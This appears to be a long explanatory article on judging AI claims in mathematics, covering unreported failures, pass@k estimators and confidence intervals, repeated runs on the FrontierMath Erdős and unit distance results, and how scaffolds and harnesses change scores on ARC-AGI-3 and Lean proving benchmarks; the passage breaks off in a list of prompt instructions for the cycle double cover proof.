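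Some of this information is starting to appear. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics published in June 2026, asks mathematicians to include a section on tools and computing resources in their papers. Tao calls the declaration an excellent starting point. Such a section would help readers judge costs, but an author writing about a solved problem is unlikely to list ten others on which the same model failed. First Proof opened a few more problems to the public in June and asked participants for complete transcripts and a record of the tokens or money they had used. Those records would show the human guidance and cost behind each entry, but participants who made no progress could still choose not to report it.

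Developers could deal with reporting bias more directly by publishing the list of problems before they start. Readers would then notice if a problem disappeared from the results. Tao also suggests new venues for negative and partial results, which would give people some credit for reporting a failure.

### When the missing failures matter

Not knowing how many attempts were made hardly matters if the question is whether a result is possible. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture showed that its model could find such a counterexample at least once, with whatever help it had, even if a thousand other attempts failed and were never disclosed.

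Unreported failures also matter less when there are few problems of the same kind. At the beginning of 2026, only six of the Clay institute's seven Millennium problems were still open, so a company that solves one of them can't be hiding hundreds of failures on others. But it may have made any number of attempts on each, so the success still doesn't show how the model would do on a single try.

The failures matter most when someone claims that a model is good at mathematics in general. Suppose two companies each announce that their models have solved ten problems, but one company tried its model on 20 problems and the other on 2,000. The success rates are 50 percent and 0.5 percent. Someone with a new problem of the same kind could reasonably expect help from the first model and almost none from the second.

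Mathematicians rarely publish their failures either, so the research literature has a reporting bias too. It would be unfair to compare a model's success rate on every problem it tried with a mathematician's list of published theorems. A fair comparison would give both the same problems and count every failure by either.

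## Repeating a success and estimating how often it occurs

If a model solved a problem in a single run, a reader can't tell whether it would solve the problem every time or whether the first success was luck, even with a complete list of the problems the developer tried.

What a further success adds depends on what changed between the runs:

| What changed | What another success is evidence of |
|---|---|
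| Only the model's chance choices | Repeatability: the first success was not a fluke |
| The team, the model or the scaffold | Replication: the success did not depend on a peculiarity of the first setup, such as a hint in the prompt |
| The problem | Breadth: the model can solve other problems of the same kind |

A plain rerun must use the same model version, prompt, tools and budget, and it must take place before anyone posts the solution online.

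### What a few runs can show

Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 runs, and someone wants to know the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds. Putting p = 30 percent into the formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 83 percent. On average, this method underestimates the chance. A model with a true rate of 30 percent will sometimes succeed in only two of ten runs, which lowers the estimate by 16 percentage points, and sometimes in four, which raises it by only 9.

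The standard estimator avoids this bias. For c successes in n attempts, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. This is the share of all groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success. Ten runs contain 252 groups of five, of which 21 consist entirely of failures, so pass@5 is 231/252, or 92 percent. The estimator is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. For k = 8 it gives 100 percent, simply because there were only seven failures and any group of eight must include a success.

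Sometimes a user needs every run to succeed. The estimated probability that all k attempts do is

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For two attempts and the same ten runs, the estimated chance that both succeed is 3/45, or 7 percent. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 92 percent chance of at least one success in five tries or a 7 percent chance of two successes in two. Either figure alone will give readers a very different impression than the other would.

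Both figures are also uncertain because they come from only ten runs. An exact 95 percent interval gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the results. A model with a true success rate at the lower end would do this well or better only 2.5 percent of the time, and one at the upper end would do this badly or worse 2.5 percent of the time.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
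|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5–100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–71% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 54–100% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |

A single success rules out only success rates below 2.5 percent. Six successes in a row are much better evidence, but a model that succeeds 54 percent of the time would still achieve that in about one of every 40 sets of six attempts. A model that usually succeeds could also fail three times in a row.

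These intervals account only for chance variation. They assume independent runs under the same conditions, and they don't correct for a larger budget, a better prompt or a biased choice of which runs to count.

### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 conjectures, one attempt each

FrontierMath Erdős provides the best public data on both breadth and repeatability. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his website. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human's solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

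Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, but they could run mathematical software, delegate work to copies of themselves and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and Comparator checked their submissions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

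One of Astra's successes was #74, which is about colouring graphs. A graph consists of points, some of which are joined by lines, and a colouring must give joined points different colours. If two colours are enough, the graph is bipartite. Erdős and two colleagues studied infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, meaning that every part with n points can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) lines. They suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grows. Astra proved that if f(n) grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. The proof cost $218 and took 15 hours.

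The other success was #126, which concerns the product of all the pairwise sums of any n different whole numbers. Astra proved that the number of different primes dividing this product must grow faster than any fixed multiple of log n. This took 16 hours and cost $247.

The score would have been three of 68 if one result had not exceeded the $300 limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when the test took place, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that reached the metered limit had really spent $545 to $572. Astra disproved #1 in an attempt that really cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. They acknowledge that this correction is imperfect, because the model could see how much of its budget was left and might have worked differently if it had seen the true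 amount.

Two successes out of 68 is a rate of 3 percent, with an exact interval of 0.4 to 10 percent. For a model with no successes, the interval is 0 to 5 percent, so the two overlap considerably. The scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the models' results differed on only two conjectures. If the models were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, and there would be a 1 in 4 chance that both favoured Astra.

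The 68 conjectures also provide less information than 68 unrelated problems would. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that one new insight might settle all seven, though they would be surprised if it did. Three more conjectures give competing answers to the same question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours.

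Astra's 3 percent success rate also doesn't apply to famous Erdős problems in general, because the list includes only problems that were still open in August 2026. It leaves out the unit distance conjecture and two other well-known problems that AI had already solved. Bloom calls those three solutions a watershed. A benchmark built from the remaining problems will tend to be harder than the original collection.

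### Trying the same conjectures again

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, often with larger budgets or changes to the software around it. These were therefore not strict reruns, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Adamczewski and Bloom warn against reading the results as a benchmark score. The totals below include the original attempt.

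| Conjecture | Resolved in | Successes after the first one | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 5 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | None, in one attempt at most | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | None, in one attempt at most | $617 |

(The third column assumes that the benchmark attempt came first in each case.)

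Astra completed between two and five attempts at each of another 56 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and resolved none of them. The failures on any one conjecture are weak evidence of a low success rate, since even five failures are compatible with a rate of 52 percent. Together, the 172 failures show that Astra's success rate on most of these conjectures is low, because otherwise it would be extremely unlikely to fail every time.

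Across the 61 conjectures with repeated attempts, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7 percent. It succeeded every time on two conjectures, occasionally on three, and never on the other 56, so the average is a poor estimate of its success rate on any one of them.

The costs support the same conclusion. Adamczewski and Bloom expect a resolution to cost roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3 percent success rate. But that is an average over a list of conjectures not yet attempted, where the easiest are resolved first. The first run, on the benchmark, cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra resolved only two more conjectures for the extra $200,000 or so, although some of that money was spent on repeating earlier successes.

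The repeats strengthen the case that Astra is better than the other models. On #74, all five of its later attempts succeeded, while each of the other four models had failed in its only attempt. If all nine attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the probability that all five successes would be Astra's is 1 in 126. For #126, the probability is 1 in 35. The later attempts did not all use the same configuration, but every success on these two conjectures cost less than $300, so a larger budget can't explain the difference.

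When a model solves the same problem more than once, its solutions may use different arguments. After a quick examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six disproofs of #74 contained three distinct arguments, as did its four proofs of #126. The two disproofs of #1 seemed essentially the same. Different arguments for the same result are some evidence that the model didn't depend on one lucky idea, though Adamczewski and Bloom caution that it will take time to judge how different the proofs really are.

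### Leaving out the first success

The table lists later successes separately because counting the first successful run would bias the estimate of how often success occurs. People rerun a problem or write about it because that run succeeded, and they might have dropped the problem if it had failed.

Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance on each of 68 problems. After one attempt at each, it will have solved about two of them. The developer now runs those two problems five more times. On average, the later runs will succeed 3 percent of the time, which is the true rate. If the developer includes the first run, each problem starts with one success in one attempt, and the average reported rate is

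(1 + 5 × 0.03) / 6 ≈ 19 percent.

That is six times too high, although the developer has reported every run honestly. More reruns shrink the error but never quite remove it.

For #74, leaving out the first success changes 6 of 6 into 5 of 5. The observed rate stays at 100 percent, but the lower end of the interval falls from 54 to 48 percent, so a rate below one half can no longer be ruled out. The correction has a larger effect on #1, where the observed rate falls from one half to one third.

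#548 and #571 are trickier. Deleting the success would leave two failures for each, but this would bias the rate downwards, because the benchmark attempt failed before anyone knew the problem was within reach. The clean method is to count only the runs made after the first success, and each problem had at most one such run. Three attempts therefore show that Astra can resolve these conjectures, but they give almost no information about how often it would do so.

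### The unit distance conjecture

The announcement with the best-known repeat measurements concerns a problem Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one inch apart if you put n points on a sheet of paper.

Placing n points in a row one inch apart gives n − 1 pairs at that distance, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid gives more. With a spacing of 1/5 inch, a point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours one inch away, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65 inch, it has 16. Erdős adjusted the spacing as n grew and obtained about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

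Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the maximum number of pairs would be less than n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), is much higher and dates from 1984.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014.

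Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. It treats points in the plane as complex numbers, so that two points are a unit apart when their difference has size 1. Erdős's grid then consists of the numbers a + bi, with a and b whole, divided by a fixed number. The new construction generalises this grid:

1. **Use more dimensions.** Replace the numbers a + bi with numbers from larger systems, called number fields. Their analogues of whole numbers form a regular lattice in a space with 2f dimensions, and f can be as large as you like. Erdős's grid is the case f = 1.
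2. **Find many steps of length 1.** In suitable fields, an ordinary prime number splits into many factors. There are so many ways to combine these factors that some combinations must match, and the matches produce a huge number of lattice steps with length 1. The number of such steps grows exponentially with f.
3. **Keep other quantities under control.** Larger fields also tend to have sparser lattices and more obstacles to factorisation, which could cancel the gain. A theory due to Golod and Shafarevich supplies an endless sequence of fields in which these effects grow slowly enough.
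4. **Flatten the lattice.** Take the lattice points in a bounded region and project them onto the plane. There are at most A^f of them, and twice the number of unit pairs is at least B^f, where A and B are fixed and B is larger than A.

So the n points have at least ½ · n^(log B / log A) unit pairs. The exponent is fixed and greater than 1, which contradicts the conjecture. In Erdős's grid, f stays at 1, and the number of unit steps grows more slowly than any power of n.

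The new arrangements have more unit pairs than Erdős's only when the number of points is enormous, so a computer could not have confirmed the result by counting pairs in a modest example. People had to check the proof itself. *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, illustrates a similarly built arrangement of 1,345 points. It has 5,916 unit pairs, fewer than the 7,632 that Erdős's method gets from 1,296 points.

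### How people checked it

In OpenAI's podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, three of the researchers involved described the first checks. They asked the model whether its proof was correct, but didn't trust the answer. Then they showed the proof to two mathematicians at the company, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. Sawhney first said it was definitely wrong, and later put the chance that it was right at 50 percent. After thinking about it for a day, the two had found no mistake.

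Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI, including Alon, Bloom, Sawin and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, then wrote the companion paper with the simplified proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that OpenAI solicited this paper, so these outside reviewers examined the result at the company's request.

Their paper is nevertheless strong evidence that the proof is correct, because they simplified the argument as well as approving it. After reading the proof, Sawin noticed that the model had used many splitting primes where one would do. They also replaced one family of fields with another that is simpler to write about. A quick reading could have missed an error in the original, but the nine worked through a second, shorter proof of the theorem themselves.

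### What OpenAI found when it tried again

Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex to improve the presentation. "In one shot" describes the successful run. It doesn't mean that OpenAI ran the model only once or that the model would succeed every time.

The researchers said on the podcast that they had been testing two internal models on a selected set of Erdős problems and saw correct solutions from both. Under the definitions used here, the second model's success is a replication, but a fairly weak one, because the same team ran both models and the two may have shared much of their training.

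After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. One of the researchers said on the podcast that with a lot of thinking time the model "can get almost 50% correct". According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's chart also shows success about half the time with the largest amount of computing.

This evidence is valuable because it rules out the disproof being a one-in-a-thousand accident. If the success rate at that budget really is about one half, OpenAI would have had an even chance of finding no proof in a single run, but a 75 percent chance of finding at least one in two runs and a 97 percent chance in five.

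Neither the researchers' remark nor the text of the announcement gives the number of runs behind "almost 50 percent," so it is unclear how firmly the evidence supports that figure. Five successes in ten runs would be compatible with any rate from 19 to 81 percent, and 50 in 100 with any rate from 40 to 60 percent. The researchers also said that accuracy rose with thinking time, so the rate applies only to the amount of thinking time used. OpenAI measured the rate on its own unreleased model.

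The success rate from repeated runs on one problem doesn't show how the model would do on other open problems. OpenAI chose this problem for repeated runs because the model had already solved it. The company's later announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, adds some evidence of breadth, with results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. But OpenAI presented these results as a selection, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate across open problems.

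### Reruns after the proof is public

Outsiders can no longer repeat OpenAI's test cleanly, even if the company gives them access to the model. The model could search the web during its runs, and in one of them it did. OpenAI put the proof on its website on 20 May, after those runs, so a model that searches the web today could find it, along with the companion paper and many articles that explain it.

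Turning off web access doesn't rule out recall in newer models, because their training data may include the proof. A later model that solves the problem in ten out of ten runs might be reproducing that proof. Rewording the problem makes word-for-word recall harder, but a model that has learned the proof's main idea can still apply it.

An older model avoids the training problem, but the person running it now knows the answer. Understanding AI reports that soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. This suggests that a public model already had much of the necessary ability. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would have found the disproof without help, since the right hint is very hard to choose without having seen the solution.

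Even asking a model to disprove the conjecture would help it a lot, because a model that tries to prove a false statement can use its whole budget without making progress. A brief mention of number fields might also be enough to help.

A clean replication would need a model whose training ended before the announcement, no web access, and a prompt that was either copied word for word from the original test or written by someone who hadn't seen the proof. If no such model is available, new problems provide better evidence than more runs on the original problem. They test whether the model can make discoveries of this kind, which is a slightly different question but usually the one people want answered.

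### How often is often enough

Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how reliably it has to succeed. If one success is enough, OpenAI's model could solve the unit distance problem. If it has to succeed in half of all runs, its reported success rate is right at the threshold, and if it has to succeed in 80 percent, it falls well short.

The standard also determines how many runs a tester needs. Even if a model never fails, the lower end of the exact interval rises slowly:

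| Success rate to establish | Unbroken successes needed |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 6 |
| At least 80% | 17 |
| At least 95% | 72 |
| At least 99% | 368 |

Astra's solutions to #74 cost an average of $159 each. If every run succeeded, showing that its success rate on this problem is at least 80 percent would cost about $2,700, and showing that it is at least 99 percent would cost more than $58,000. Hardly anyone would pay that for a theorem that needs only one proof, but it might be worthwhile for a task that a company plans to give a model thousands of times.

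A better success rate can look like a small or a large improvement, depending on the standard. Suppose a developer updates a model that solved a problem in 3 of 10 runs, and the new version solves it in 6 of 10. Pass@5 goes from 92 to 100 percent, so a user who can make five attempts will barely notice. The chance of two successes in two attempts goes from 7 to 33 percent, nearly five times as high. (The evidence for any improvement is still thin. If the two versions were equally good and had these nine successes between them, the new one would come out at least this far ahead about 18 percent of the time.)

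Work with many steps often requires a high success rate on each step. If a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently, it completes the job without a mistake only 11 percent of the time. To complete 80 percent of such jobs, it would need to get each step right about 98 percent of the time.

### When a low rate is good enough

A low success rate is not a serious problem if someone can easily recognise the right answer. In FrontierMath Erdős, the 172 failed attempts on unresolved conjectures used a lot of computing, but no mathematician had to read a false proof, because Comparator accepts only valid proofs.

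Companies can pursue many projects with a small chance of success more easily than individual mathematicians can. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered an approach to the unit distance problem like the one that succeeded. According to Understanding AI, he gave it up because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. A company can run a model on hundreds of these projects at once and look only at the results that pass a check.

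A low success rate matters more when experts have to check each proof. Sawhney and Sellke needed a day before they were fairly confident in one proof, and Sawhney's first impression had been wrong. Finding a correct proof would take about two such checks at a success rate of 50 percent and about 100 at 1 percent.

When successes are rare, an imperfect checker can also accept more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half of a model's 10,000 answers are correct, the checker accepts 5,000 correct answers and 250 wrong ones, so about 95 percent of the accepted answers are correct. If only 1 percent are correct, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17 percent of the accepted answers are correct. The share falls because there are fewer correct answers and more wrong ones, even though the checker's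 error rate is the same.

Without a checker, running the model again may not help. Taking the most common answer works when correct answers agree and mistakes are scattered. A model that is right 30 percent of the time, with its errors spread over dozens of answers, can become very accurate this way. But if it gives the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, that answer will win the vote, and more runs will make the mistake more certain. Voting often can't be used for long proofs, because two correct proofs may look quite different and two wrong ones may reach the same conclusion.

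Some tasks don't allow a second attempt. A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis or a company that pays a fraudulent invoice can't always undo the result after discovering the error. For such tasks, the relevant figure is pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

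## Separating the model from the software around it

A success rate describes a model working inside a particular scaffold, and the same model can do far better in one scaffold than in another. An early example comes from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved more than 32 percent of the problems on the first attempt. When Epoch AI ran its own test, the model solved 11 percent.

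*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by an employee of the European AI Office, quotes Epoch AI's guesses at what caused the 21-point gap between the two tests. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also prompted the model to use Python. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later added that OpenAI's version had much longer to reason than the version available to users. Because so many things may have differed, outsiders couldn't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

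### Degrees of support

The software around a model ranges from doing almost nothing to doing most of the planning. The table lists six common arrangements, ordered from least to most support. Many systems combine several of them.

| Support | What it adds | What chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | Nothing | The model |
| Long internal reasoning | Time to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again | The model |
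| Tools | Exact calculation, and information the model hasn't learned | The model |
| A loop that checks and revises | Reports of errors, and further tries after a wrong answer | The model, but the software decides when to stop |
| Many parallel copies | Several approaches at once, and checking by copies that didn't write the answer | The copies, or software that assigns their work |
| A search program | A strategy for choosing among many partial solutions over thousands of calls to the model | Mostly the program |

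Only the first two are unscaffolded. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a system of the last kind, AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind built to prove theorems in Lean. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro modify a collection of unfinished proofs and can pass a difficult step to AlphaProof, a specialised prover. Another Gemini model ranks the proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the program uses the rankings to decide which ones to develop. Three different models contribute to a proof from this system, so it is not the work of a single model.

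Parallel copies are harder to classify. Sixty-four copies of one trained network count as a single model if a model is what a developer trains and sells, but they can do the work of 64 people who confer. Users can't always tell how many copies are running. Google's 2025 olympiad model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, and the user of a product that works this way sees only one prompt and one answer.

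The boundary between model and scaffold also moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on ARC Prize's set of games, outside researchers first built a scaffold around OpenAI's GPT-3 to make it write out its reasoning. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and released it as part of its model o1, and such reasoning is now an ordinary part of the model itself.

### Comparing at equal budget

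To find out what each part contributes, a tester can run the same model with and without the scaffold, and different models in the same scaffold, with an equal budget each time. In this invented example, each combination tries the same 100 problems and may spend up to $50 on each:

| Problems solved | Simple loop | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 35 |
| Newer model | 45 | 50 |

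Reading across the rows, the scaffold adds 15 solved problems for the older model but only 5 for the newer one. Reading down the columns, the newer model solves 25 more problems than the older one in the simple loop and 15 more in the scaffold.

If the developer announces an improvement from 20 to 50, there are two correct ways to divide the 30 extra problems. The model accounts for 25 and the scaffold for 5 if the model is changed first, but each accounts for 15 if the scaffold is changed first. The divisions differ because the newer model can solve some problems for which the older one needed the scaffold. A reader who sees only the two scores can't work out either division and might credit the scaffold with the whole gain.

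The budget has to be equal because an elaborate scaffold usually calls the model many times. Suppose a plain attempt costs $5 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, while a scaffold costs $50 and succeeds half the time. The same $50 would pay for ten plain attempts. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, so plain repetition is better than the scaffold. If the model instead solves the same tenth of the problems every time, repetition adds nothing and the scaffold's advantage is real. The tester has to run the ten attempts to find out which is the case. The attempts also need the same checker as the scaffold, to choose which of the ten answers to keep.

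*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares VISTA, a scaffold that revises its own memory while a model plays ARC-AGI-3's games, with a control in which the model keeps trying but the scaffold stays fixed. Extra computing alone therefore can't explain a difference between the two. The paper finds a clear benefit from letting the scaffold change.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two kinds of memory

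ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the clearest measurements of a scaffold's effect. If the median person finishes a level of a game in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115 percent. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25 percent. Memory is valuable under this scoring because a model that forgets a rule has to use extra actions to find it again.

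In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent in ARC Prize's official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to lost memory. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, which it calls compaction. On the 25 public games, these two changes raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

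OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, that means compaction and keeping its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort (costs to the nearest $1,000):

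| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

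The two best-known scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different levels of effort. When effort was the same, the Provider Adapter scored higher than the Standard harness, by 36 points at max effort and 45 at high. A larger budget can't explain the gain, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any in the Provider Adapter, where even the lowest score was close to the maximum.

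News reports often compare Astra's score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison itself, points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter.

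Dividing the difference the other way would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the same games. The closest available score is OpenAI's 38.3 percent, but that is for the public games, and in the official harness the model scored higher on those than on the games compared here.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compares scores from different harnesses. OpenAI reports 38.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol using a different harness from the official one, in which Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). When both models were tested in the official harness, Claude Opus 5 was far ahead. Even a shared harness may not test models under equal conditions. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface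 already offered.

### When extra features make no difference

Extra support doesn't always help. OEIS Open consists of 492 unproved conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on lists of whole numbers. One is that 43 is the largest number that you can write with at most two different digits in every base from 3 up to one less than the number itself. (It is 1121 in base 3, 223 in base 4, and 111 in base 6.) A model proved this in Lean for about $5.

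Adamczewski's basic agent is a model in a loop with a command line, a text editor and a report of the remaining budget. He compared it with two variants, one that could search 476,000 mathematics papers and one that had subagents, a lasting memory, a to-do list and a longer prompt. Each variant tried the same random subset of 100 conjectures, with up to $200 for each. Across all three versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 36 and 41 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 28 or 29 percent. Adamczewski concludes that the variants had no effect on accuracy.

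A score based on 100 conjectures has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit. The papers might also help more with other problems. Almost half of the conjectures concern sequences whose entries list no links or references, so there may have been little to find. Adamczewski and Bloom still gave every model in FrontierMath Erdős both the papers and the subagents, in case future models make better use of them.

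In OEIS Open, each tenfold increase in spending alone raised the share of conjectures solved by about ten percentage points. A scaffold that costs ten times as much as the basic agent should therefore beat it by more than ten points before its design gets any credit.

AlphaProof Nexus had earlier resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 with the basic agent, at a similar cost of roughly $10 per success. Adamczewski takes this as evidence that simple scaffolds work well, but Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in AlphaProof Nexus. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

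### h1 and AlphaProof Nexus

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used the same model on both sides of the comparison in *h1*. Their scaffold, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, see any errors after each change and search Mathlib. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks the proof. If the check fails, a language model summarises what the work so far has established and what went wrong, and the next round starts with the same file and that summary. This continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. The software doesn't specify how to divide up the proof or which approach to try.

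They ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six Erdős problems for which AlphaProof Nexus had published separate results. AlphaProof Nexus also comes in a basic version, a simple loop much like h1. The main comparison covers the five problems that all three systems solved at least once:

| System | Success rate | Average cost when successful |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic AlphaProof Nexus, at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) | 75.4% | $191 |
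| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |

These costs leave out searches that never found a proof. When Moalla and colleagues included h1's failures, its average cost rose to $138. Three shorter h1 attempts cost $202 to reach at least the same success rate, so one long attempt was cheaper here. Repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets.

Full AlphaProof Nexus solved the sixth problem, #125, but all 16 h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts. Leaving this problem out favours h1. If the success rates in the table are simple averages over the five problems, full AlphaProof Nexus would have the higher average over all six as long as it solved #125 more than 32.5 percent of the time.

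Moalla and colleagues also tried different models in h1. One of their tests, FormalQualBench, has 23 theorems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. It allows a real, though incomplete, version of the two-by-two table, in which the more elaborate scaffold is another team's system, MerLean:

| Theorems proved, no time limit | h1 | MerLean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | Not reported |

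With the older model, MerLean proved one more theorem than h1, at $118 per proof compared with $44 for h1. Switching h1 to the newer model let it prove four more theorems. Moalla and colleagues expect the advantage of elaborate scaffolds to shrink as models improve, but they acknowledge that MerLean would probably improve with a newer model too. Until someone tests MerLean with the newer model, nobody knows whether its advantage over h1 would disappear.

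The scaffold still matters. On 100 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 in h1 but only 18 in AxProverBase, another simple loop, with a limit of $20 per problem in both. AxProverBase makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 allows small corrections. The models' ranking also depended on the loop, with Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Flash in AxProverBase but behind it in h1.

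A weak simple loop can therefore make an elaborate scaffold look better than it is. Goedel-Architect compares its scaffold, which plans a proof before writing it, with a simpler method that solved 54.5 percent of 200 Putnam problems with 32 attempts per problem. With the same model, h1 solved 89 percent of the full set of 672 with one attempt per problem. But a pass@1 score is hard to interpret on its own, because the amount of work in one attempt can vary widely. Some of h1's successful attempts, on various tests, took up to 95 hours or more than 1,000 rounds of revision.

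### The cycle double cover proof

On 10 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public and announced that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians proposed in the 1970s. The conjecture says that in a network of points joined by lines, you can choose a collection of cycles, or loops, so that every line belongs to exactly two of them.

For a cube, the outlines of the six faces work, because every edge borders two faces. The conjecture excludes networks with a bridge, a line that is the only connection between two parts, because no cycle can pass through a bridge. Mathematicians had proved many special cases but not the general statement.

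The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the model found its proof in just under an hour, using 64 subagents in parallel. OpenAI also published the prompt, which contained much of the scaffold in words. It gave the model several kinds of instruction:

- Assume that a complete proof exists. Don't search the internet to check whether anyone has settled the conjecture, and don't answer that it is open.
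- Don't return partial results, summaries of earlier research or explanations of why the problem is hard.
- Keep most of the agents from knowing which approach looks most promising, so that they think independently.
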